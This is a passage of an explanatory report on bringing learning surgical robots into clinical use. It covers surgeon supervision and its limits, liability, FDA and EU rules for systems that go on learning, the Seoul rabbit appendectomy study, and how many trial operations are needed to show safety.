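where e is the share of operations in which the robot would cause an injury if nobody stepped in, and c is the share of those errors that the surgeon catches in time. If e is 2% and c is 95%, the robot injures 0.1% of patients, fewer than the 0.3% assumed for surgeons in the earlier illustration. If the surgeon catches only 80% of the errors, the rate is 0.4%.

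Corrections also teach the robot only about errors the surgeon noticed. If both the policy and the surgeon misidentify an inflamed duct, nobody steps in, and the data record the wrong clip as correct. Engineers can fix this only by finding out what happened to the patient afterwards. Granados and colleagues note that researchers usually study data from before, during and after surgery separately, and that linking them by hand is slow.

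Before agreeing to let a robot operate under supervision, a patient should know which steps it will perform, how often surgeons have had to step in, and whether the software has changed since that rate was measured.

A robot that explores makes additional errors in order to learn. Even if a competent robot tried only variations that surgeons consider equally good, such as stitches 2.8 or 3 millimetres apart, patients would have to know that chance partly determines how it operates. Such variation could improve only a robot that already sews well.

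A cautious developer would start with recordings and let the robot act only after silent prediction had gone well. *Humanoid Robots in the Operating Room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes a framework for bringing AI-controlled robots into surgery in stages.

### Can a surgeon catch the error in time?

The safety of supervised action depends on c, the share of errors that the surgeon catches. Nagy and Haidegger call supervision essential at level 2 autonomy, where the surgeon must recognise and solve any problem. At level 3 and above, the robot must recognise an unexpected event and either deal with it or ask the surgeon to take over, so the robot's reaction time also matters.

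To stop an error, the surgeon has to notice it, decide to step in, press a pedal or take hold of the controllers, and wait for the arms to halt. The half-second reaction assumed earlier may be realistic for an alert surgeon who expects the problem. But in driving simulators, people who have let the car drive itself often need several seconds to take over, because they must first work out what is happening. In three seconds, an instrument moving at 5 millimetres a second travels 15 millimetres, far enough to cut through a duct a few millimetres wide.

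Attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Supervising a robot that rarely fails is a similar job. In an invented example, engineers halve the robot's error rate from 2% to 1%, but the surgeon becomes less attentive and catches 80% of errors instead of 95%. The injury rate then doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A more reliable robot can therefore injure more patients if its safety depends on someone watching it.

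Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The finding is worrying for surgery because a surgeon would usually have to take over when the operation had become difficult.

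Granados and colleagues cite evidence that people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The results were worst for decision-making. A supervised robot could therefore be safer than a surgeon working alone but less safe than the robot working alone.

Designers can remove the time pressure from brief, irreversible actions. The robot can stop before it closes a clip, outline the duct on the screen and wait for approval, much as STAR waited before each firing of its needle. Pausing helps less during dissection, where any of several hundred small movements might tear something. A surgeon who has approved 500 correct clips may also approve the next one without looking closely. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, and some insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays to keep the screeners alert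 and measure how many they miss. Surgeons could take such tests in a simulator, which would at least provide an estimate of c.

### Who is liable

If the surgeon misses an error, a court may have to decide who pays. In general, negligence law covers a surgeon's mistakes and product liability law covers defects in a robot. Granados and colleagues warn that when a surgeon and a robot share control, it will be unclear whether the surgeon, the algorithm or the manufacturer was at fault. They would have the AI propose several next steps, each with its estimated chance of a good outcome, and leave the surgeon to choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out.

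Having a surgeon approve each decision could work for choosing where to put a clip, but not for a policy that makes ten decisions a second. Holding the surgeon responsible anyway would create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Learning makes it harder to assign blame, since a policy might learn a harmful behavior from corrections in one hospital and injure a patient in another.

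In the United States, stricter regulation could make it harder for patients to sue. Most surgical robots are in class II, for moderate risk, and Granados and colleagues think the FDA may have to move more autonomous ones to class III. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that this approval blocks many claims under state law that a device was unsafe. The EU is making claims easier. Its new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

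### Locked models and planned changes

A white paper on liability from SAGES (2025), a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, describes machine learning as "characterized by continuous learning that adapts to new data". But according to Granados and colleagues, the vast majority of AI software approved by the FDA has a locked model, which the maker cannot change without a new review.

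With a locked model, the policy used on patients is the one that passed the tests. But its known weaknesses remain until a new version passes review. In December 2022, the US Congress wrote a compromise into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

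The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan should have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether all devices will change in the same way, and whether a person or the software will put the changes into effect.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance and release the update.
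3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. These recommendations are not binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, a maker that departs from it generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device.

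The latest known edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) keeps the three parts. It also explains when a change still requires a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA wanted to finalise a separate guidance in 2026 on change plans for medical devices in general.

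Most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a study covering 2023 to 2025, in which Patryk Dabek and colleagues called the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

### A change plan for a robot that places clips

The FDA's 2024 guidance describes six hypothetical devices, including an intensive-care alarm and software that recommends ventilator settings, but none is a surgical robot. The plan below, including its numbers, is therefore invented, but it follows the FDA's structure. The surgeon marks a spot on the cystic duct, and the robot places a clip there once the surgeon confirms it. When the robot goes on sale, 90% of its clips land within a millimetre of the mark.

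| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | We will retrain the policy on recorded operations and surgeons' corrections until at least 93% of clips land within a millimetre of the mark. We will release at most two updates a year, the same for every robot. The surgeon will still mark the duct and confirm every clip. |
| Protocol: data | We will collect consecutive operations from 20 hospitals, including patients with severe inflammation, and keep recordings from five other hospitals for testing. |
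| Protocol: retraining | We will change only the policy. The speed limit and the confirmation step will stay as they are. |
| Protocol: testing | We will run closed-loop tests ex vivo. The new policy must not clip an unmarked structure in 1,000 attempts or become less accurate on unusual anatomy. |
| Protocol: release | We will start with five hospitals, tell their surgeons what has changed, and restore the old version if complications rise. |
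| Impact assessment | Accuracy could improve on average but fall for rare anatomy, so we will test those cases separately. |

Even for this modest change, the maker would need about 1,350 clip placements with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 93%.

If the new policy passes, the maker can release it and document the change in its own records. But if the policy also learns to recognise the cystic duct by itself and the maker wants to drop the surgeon's mark, the maker would have to apply again, because the plan does not cover that change. In a similar example from the FDA, retraining improves the intensive-care alarm enough to predict when a patient will become unstable, and the maker needs a new application to add this claim. The maker of the clip robot would probably also have to apply again if it could not follow its own protocol, for instance because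 the test hospitals had changed how they mark ducts.

Under a plan like this, a robot could learn from supervised operations in batches. The FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", and suggests that makers set limits on such updates. But a robot that changed after every patient could hardly meet the testing standard in this example, because each new version would need its own 1,000 attempts. Updating in batches delays each improvement by some months, but the delay does patients little harm if the robot was already safe enough to sell.

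### European rules for systems that go on learning

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must normally repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

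Article 15 also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it learns from later. Supervised surgery could easily create one. If surgeons approve the robot's suggestions out of habit, each approval will count in the training data as evidence that the suggestion was right, and retraining will reinforce the suggestion. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to interrupt the system and that providers make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For medical devices, these duties are among those postponed to August 2028.

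### What the King's College London group asks for

Granados and colleagues want standard protocols for devices that keep learning, covering how, and for which patients, the maker updates and tests them. They would require audit trails and automatic checks for declining performance, and have regulators carry out spot checks. They also want existing databases of device problems, such as the FDA's MAUDE, to add categories for failures specific to AI, such as model performance that drifts over time. Finally, they ask hospitals to make sure surgeons keep their manual skills.

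The group is also concerned about the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which a maker can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers can add significant features step by step while claiming equivalence each time, a practice critics call predicate creep. In a study the article cites, most recalls of AI-enabled devices involved recently authorised products with poor clinical validation. A robot could gradually become autonomous in the same way, without a thorough review of the whole system.

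These demands are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the group's vision. In *Frontiers in Science*'s press release, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, Granados looks forward to "systems that learn from every procedure". The article describes robots that learn on their own hardware during clinical use and adapt to each surgeon's preferences and each patient's anatomy. This would help protect privacy, because the data could stay in the hospital. But if a thousand robots adapt separately, they will have a thousand different policies, and a test of one will provide little evidence about the others. Robots in one hospital will also no longer learn from those in another, which was their main advantage over human trainees. The article also does not specify how much testing a regulator should require before a robot may change how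 it operates. In the clip example, that requirement determines whether the robot can learn after every patient or only twice a year.

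## What the tests so far show about operating on a living patient

How much testing a robot needs before it operates on people depends partly on how well tests with recordings, simulators and dead organs predict what it will do in a living body. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these tests and how many successes should count as proof. The most useful evidence so far comes from an experiment on eight rabbits in Seoul.

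### The rabbit appendectomies in Seoul

In a study released in September 2026, Yee and colleagues from Seoul National University and the company Rosota fitted ordinary laparoscopic instruments with sensors to train a robot on hand-held surgery. They mounted a small sensor unit on the part of the shaft that stays outside the body. A motion sensor measures how the instrument tilts and turns, a light sensor pointing down the shaft measures the distance to the trocar, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. These readings are enough to reconstruct how the tip moves because a straight instrument in a trocar can only tilt, turn and slide.

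The team checked the sensors by having a robot arm move an instrument along a known path. The depth reading was accurate to about 1.4 millimetres. When they tried to locate the shaft from the endoscope video instead, the median error was 10.7 millimetres.

For the demonstrations, a surgeon removed the appendix from each of four live rabbits. The surgeon first rehearsed the cut repeatedly with the electric current off, pressing the pedal that normally supplies it, and then burned through the appendix once with the current on. After the team discarded faulty recordings, 849 demonstrations remained, totaling 135 minutes. They cover four phases: approaching the appendix with a grasper, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting.

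The researchers trained a diffusion policy on these recordings. In one day, the policy operated on four other live rabbits using two general-purpose robot arms. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to indicate the next phase. The surgeon could take over at any moment. Current could flow only if several conditions held at once, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument, two requests in a row from the policy, and an operator's permission.

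| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 seconds | 16.8 seconds | 14.7 seconds | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | None |
| Largest distance between shaft and trocar point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not applicable |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not given |
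| Alive after a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first three rabbits, the policy carried out every step from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints in an awkward position. The software that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could move anything, and the team finished the operation by hand. During the week after surgery, the team found no gross abnormality in any of the animals.

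Yee and colleagues believe that no learned policy had used electrosurgery in a live animal before. The policy also handled the instruments gently. The team had set the robot to stop if a shaft moved more than 5 millimetres from the trocar point, and on the day of the operations, readings exceeded that limit only while a person was teleoperating the arms. But the policy controlled the robot for only 66 seconds in total across the three operations. The lead author and several others work for Rosota, and the paper was still awaiting acceptance at a 2027 robotics conference.

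The robot also relied on the surgeon to signal each change of phase with a key press. The team had trained a second network to recognise the phase from the video, so that the robot could switch from lifting to cutting without the surgeon's input. With the endoscope used on the day, the network's output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random (25%).

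### From dead tissue to a living body

One argument for trusting tests on dead tissue is that grasping, lifting and cutting are much the same task in a cadaver as in a live animal. The Seoul study partly supports this argument. The researchers chose the policy's design in a simulator they built from scans of a dead rabbit's organs. They then ran a policy of that design on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes, and it never strained the trocar. The same design also worked in live rabbits.

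The study provides less evidence about whether the skill itself carries over, because the policy that operated on the live rabbits had never trained on dead ones. The team retrained it from scratch on the live recordings. They did test whether starting from the cadaver-trained policy would have helped, by comparing how well the two versions predicted a surgeon's recorded movements. (A lower error is better.)

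| Share of the live recordings used | Error with cadaver training first | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.221 | 1.413 |
| 50% | 1.176 | 1.173 |
| 100% | 1.157 | 1.173 |

Cadaver training reduced offline error by 14% when live recordings were scarce and made almost no difference otherwise. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must train on live tissue. That goes further than the evidence, because offline error predicted performance poorly in the team's own simulator tests, and they did not compare the policies with and without cadaver training in live rabbits. For human surgery, the first row, where live recordings were scarce, may be the most relevant, since recordings of living patients with full movement data will probably be scarce for some time.

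People who distrust tests on dead tissue usually point to bleeding, breathing and smoke. Some of their evidence comes from robots without learned policies, such as STAR, which sewed less reliably in live pigs than on artificial bowel. Teleoperated humanoid robots have also been used to operate on two live pigs. According to Global Times' *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*, the second pig leaked some bile and bled from the liver, which would not have happened with a dead liver, and the team dealt with it using suction and electric current.

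The rabbit policy was not trained to handle a bleed like that, since its four phases end with the cut. Its training demonstrations also included almost no smoke. Burning tissue gives off smoke, but the surgeon used current only once per animal, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations can show any. The policy still completed its three cuts, so a few seconds of smoke evidently did not stop it. But dissecting a gallbladder from the liver can take many minutes of burning, with smoke building up in front of the camera.

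Yee and colleagues blame the clearest failure in the study, the phase network's poor results, on a change of endoscope that made the images look different from those in training. Living tissue had little to do with it, as the network had already failed on the cadaver, where it typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. The researchers compare this to a known problem with software that recognises surgical phases, which can lose accuracy when used at another hospital. Training on living patients would not prevent such a failure if the next hospital used a different camera.

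A robot must succeed on dead tissue before it is ready for a living patient, but it may still fail in the patient for several reasons. The best ex vivo result comes from *SRT-H*, and there is no known published test of that robot in a live animal, so it is uncertain how much the result shows about operating on a living patient.

### Other live-animal tests

Only a few other groups have reported a learned policy moving surgical instruments in a live animal. One is Yonghao Long's group in Hong Kong, which tested its simulator-trained policies on three short tasks. CU Medicine, the medical faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, says the animal model replicates clinical surgical conditions. Yee and colleagues say the policies learned by reinforcement learning, but He and colleagues describe the training as imitation learning. If Yee and colleagues are right, the tests are the best evidence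 so far that skills learned by trial and error in a simulator can work in a living body, at least for short tasks without electric current.

The most ambitious claim comes from the manufacturer MicroPort MedBot, whose *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* states that the company's Toumai robot completed the world's first autonomous animal operation driven by a "large model", meaning a large neural network. The announcement covers the operation in one short paragraph for investors and does not report how many animals were operated on, how often humans intervened or how any animal recovered. tech360.tv's *Chinese Robot Autonomously Performs Pig Surgery with AI Model* adds that the robot clamped and cut a bile duct in a 30-kilogram pig on 24 December. The headline of Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* describes an operation without any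 human assistance, but according to the article the robot carried out "nearly the entire procedure".

Clamping and cutting a bile duct in a live animal would be an important result because it includes the irreversible step that matters most in gallbladder surgery. But without a scientific report, nobody outside the company can tell which decisions the robot made without human help, or whether earlier attempts failed.

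Most other autonomous robots tested in live animals do something less dangerous. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot arm used only the endoscope video to steer the camera while a surgeon removed a pig's kidney. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a similar test in one pig, with a controller based on mechanics rather than a learned policy. The robot kept the surgeon's instruments in view, and the surgeon could also move the camera by hand. A badly aimed camera can delay an operation or hide a mistake, but it does not cut tissue, so success with a camera provides little evidence about a robot that holds the cautery.

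Reports that a study used AI and live animals can also be misleading, because the AI may not have been tested on the animals. *Towards autonomous robot-assisted transcatheter heart valve implantation* describes a robot that threads an artificial heart valve through the blood vessels. An operator controlled every movement in live pigs, and the researchers tested the AI guidance for positioning the valve only on a phantom. The humanoid robots also relied on surgeons for the crucial step. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) explains that the surgeons clipped the duct and closed off the artery with ordinary laparoscopic instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot.

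### Judging safety from recordings

Engineers could more easily avoid testing on live animals if they could tell from recordings alone whether a policy is safe. The Seoul team did not set out to test whether this is possible, but their simulator tests are the best evidence on it in surgery.

The researchers compared 31 designs in the simulator, giving each one 16 attempts of 15 seconds. The main safety measure was the trocar violation. An instrument should pivot at the point where it passes through the abdominal wall, but the shaft shifts sideways there if the policy pushes hard against tissue or drives the instrument into the floor of the scene. In a patient, this would drag the trocar, the tube the instrument passes through, through muscle and skin. The simulator counted a shift of more than 10 millimetres as a violation and ended the attempt.

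One set of designs differed only in how much of the image-processing network could change during training. This network, DINOv3, is a stack of blocks that had already been trained on a huge collection of ordinary images. The team either kept every block fixed or let training adjust the last one, two, three or four.

| Blocks that training could adjust | Offline error | Attempts with a trocar violation | Full approach without a violation |
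|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| One | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

A full approach means that the policy lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed the jaws on tissue. Offline error fell with each row down the table, while violations rose from one attempt in 16 to 11 in 16. Choosing the design with the lowest offline error would therefore have meant choosing the most dangerous one in the table. If the first and last designs were equally safe, a difference in violations this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

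A likely explanation is that the more adjustable networks fitted the recordings too closely. They predicted a surgeon's movements well in scenes that a surgeon had produced, but performed badly in the scenes that followed their own small errors. Ross and colleagues described this compounding of errors, which an offline test cannot detect.

Faulty recordings can also make offline error misleading. In the first version of the sensor unit, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second later than the readings for tilt and rotation. The team normally corrected for this delay. A policy trained without the correction had a lower offline error than one trained with it (0.138 versus 0.148), but it lifted the appendix without a violation in only 19% of attempts, compared with 81%. Presumably the test recordings contained the same delay as the training recordings, so the policy scored well for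 reproducing it.

Some settings affect the violation rate but not the offline error. The chosen policy predicted 16 movements, carried out three and then predicted again. When the researchers made it predict again after every movement, the violation rate rose from 19% to 69%. The offline error stayed at 0.148 because the predictions were just as accurate and only the robot's use of them had changed.

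This evidence comes from one simulator and one task, and average error is arguably a crude measure. A more specific offline test, such as whether the policy marks the right duct, could catch a dangerous policy before it touches anyone. Yee and colleagues used specific checks of this kind. Before the live operations, they tested the retrained policy on the last 5% of the demonstrations, against limits set in advance. The policy had to close the jaws when the surgeon did, and it could wrongly call for current at a rate of at most 5%. Its actual rate was 1.9%. These checks are a sensible final filter for a design that has already passed tests in which it could act, but they would not have revealed the effect of predicting after every movement.

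Tests in which the policy acts can also mislead, because a policy that does nothing never violates the trocar constraint. GR00T-H, the large model trained on pooled surgical data, had violations in only 12% of attempts, but none of the 24 saved versions the team tried ever closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. The researchers therefore chose the design that completed the most approaches rather than the one with the fewest violations.

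The simulator also overestimated the danger. It recorded violations in 19% of the chosen design's attempts. At that rate, 18 minutes on the cadaver should have produced about 13 violations, but there were none. The simulator was therefore useful for ranking designs but poor at predicting the actual rate of harm. Another simulator, or the same one with a different task, could just as easily underestimate the danger.

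On present evidence, a policy's safety cannot be judged well without letting it act, but its first trials do not have to be on a patient or even a live animal.

### How many successes are enough

Even if a robot passes all these tests and then succeeds in every operation of a small trial, its true success rate over a very large number of similar operations could be much lower than 100%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of rates that fit the results reasonably well. The method for calculating a 95% interval gives a range that includes the true rate in at least 95% of studies.

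SRT-H succeeded on eight gallbladders out of eight. If its true success rate is p, the chance of eight successes in a row is p⁸. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.63

A robot that fails in more than a third of operations would still have a small chance of matching SRT-H's perfect record.

For the rabbits, with three successes out of four, both ends need a calculation. The lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would be a 2.5% fluke, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally unlikely:

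4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.19

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.99

The study's results are thus compatible with a policy that fails four times out of five and with one that almost never fails. The fourth rabbit is included because a patient needs the whole system to work, and because the ROBODOC trial showed that leaving out operations the robot could not finish makes the remaining results harder to interpret. Excluding that rabbit could be justified on the grounds that the policy never got to act, and would make the record three out of three and raise the lower end of the range to 29%. A single success, such as the one reported for Toumai, is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

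These intervals are still useful. Tests on four live rabbits are enough to show that something is possible, which nobody knew before, and to rule out the possibility that the policy hardly ever works.

### The rule of three

Serious injuries are harder to study than ordinary failures because they should be rare. Suppose a robot performs n operations without injuring anyone. If its true injury rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

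(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / r

This is called the rule of three. (The calculation puts the whole 5% on one side because only the upper limit matters here, while the intervals above put 2.5% on each side.) For an injury rate of 0.3%, the rate this account assumes for surgeons, n is 3 divided by 0.003, or about 1,000 operations.

| Operations without an injury | Highest injury rate still compatible | A study of this size |
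|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | The pigs in a typical animal study |
| 10 | 26% | An early feasibility study |
| 80 | 3.7% | A randomised trial of a teleoperated robot |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | |

The third column shows how far normal practice is from the last row. In *Prospective single-arm study of gastric surgery in experimental animals*, surgeons tested a teleoperated robot on eight miniature pigs, with surgical success as the main outcome and no comparison group. MicroPort MedBot's *Two BMC Surgery Studies Demonstrate Comparable Clinical Performance* (2026) describes the trial of 80 patients, which compared Toumai, under a surgeon's control, with an established robot in prostate surgery. The table's 3.7% limit is generous to the new robot, since it was used on only some of those patients.

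Small studies are defensible for a teleoperated robot because a trained surgeon still makes every decision, and most of what keeps the patient safe has been tested over decades of surgery. With a learned policy, the part that chooses where to cut is new, so studies have to test it too.

Even a very safe robot could easily fail the test of 1,000 operations without an injury. If its true injury rate is 0.1%, a third of the surgeons' assumed rate, it has only a 37% chance of passing. After one injury, ruling out a rate above 0.3% would take about 1,580 operations in total, and after two it would take about 2,100.

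A direct comparison with surgeons would be larger still. Suppose both injure 0.3% of patients, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that the robot's rate is no more than 0.3 percentage points higher. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² r (1 − r) / d²

where r is the injury rate and d the largest difference that the researchers would accept. With both at 0.003, each group needs about 5,200 patients. Even a robot that passed could injure almost twice as many people as surgeons do.

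### What this means for trials in people

No sponsor could responsibly begin with 1,000 patients, so human trials would have to grow in stages. The number of patients in each stage determines which dangers it can reveal. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one injury.

| Patients in the stage | True injury rate 5% | True injury rate 1% | True injury rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 3% |
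| 100 | 99% | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Ten patients are enough to find out whether the robot's arms fit around the table and whether its policy recognises human tissue at all. But a robot that injures one patient in 20 would probably injure none of the ten. The decision to expand to 100 patients would therefore have to rest mainly on other evidence, and the surgeon would still have to approve each irreversible step.

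Researchers could learn more from each operation by counting events more common than injuries. If the surgeon steps in during 20 of 100 operations, the true intervention rate is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to tell whether the next version does better. Independent reviewers could also watch the videos and count near misses, such as when the surgeon stops a clip applier that is moving toward the wrong duct. But a policy could reduce the common, minor errors without reducing the rare ones that injure people.

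Stopping rules would limit the harm. If the team pauses the trial after the first serious injury, a robot with a true injury rate of 1% will operate on an average of 100 patients before the pause. The team would then have to find out whether the policy, the surgeon or the patient's disease caused the injury. A single injury does not prove that the robot is worse than a surgeon, because surgeons injure patients too.

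All operations in the final count should use the same version of the policy, because those done before a retraining are only indirect evidence about the new version. Monitoring would also have to continue after the robot went on sale, since even 1,000 error-free operations would not rule out a mistake that happens in one patient in 2,000.

### What bench tests and simulators can replace

Engineers can gather some of this evidence without patients. The failure in the fourth rabbit, for example, depended on the joints of the robot arm and not on the animal, so engineers could have looked for it on an empty table by handing over control from thousands of starting positions. They can also use bench tests to find out how fast the arm stops, whether the current stays off while the jaws are open, and what the robot does when the camera image freezes. For faults of this kind, a bench test may be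 better than a trial because engineers can provoke the fault as often as they like.

Simulators and dead organs can also narrow down the candidate designs. Testing all 31 on live animals would have meant operating on dozens of rabbits with policies that usually failed. After the simulator tests, only one design needed further testing.

It is more tempting, and more risky, to count bench results towards the 1,000 operations. A statistician could give each bench test a fraction w of the weight of an operation on a patient. With m clean bench tests and n clean operations, the requirement would become

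n + w m ≥ 1,000

With w at 0.1, 5,000 clean bench tests would replace 500 patients, but with w at 0.01 they would replace only 50. Estimating w would require studies that tested the same policies in both settings. Shahid and colleagues found seven, but their results varied widely and none involved a robot operating by itself on a living person, so any value of w for human surgery would be a guess.

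Repeated tests on the same organ also provide less information than the same number of tests on different organs, because attempts on the same anatomy tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts on 20 pig gallbladders, 50 on each. If the correlation between attempts on the same gallbladder is 0.1, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170, attempts on different gallbladders. The same applies to training data. The 849 rabbit demonstrations show only four appendixes, and those came from laboratory animals, while most people who have an appendectomy have an inflamed appendix.

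Bench tests cannot answer some questions, however many are run. A dead organ cannot develop a bile leak three days after an operation, and a simulator can produce one only if its designers already know which movements cause it. Live animals can reveal delayed harm, which is why the Seoul team watched its rabbits for a week, but they are usually healthier than human patients. A surgeon's attention during the 500th routine operation is also hard to study outside a hospital.
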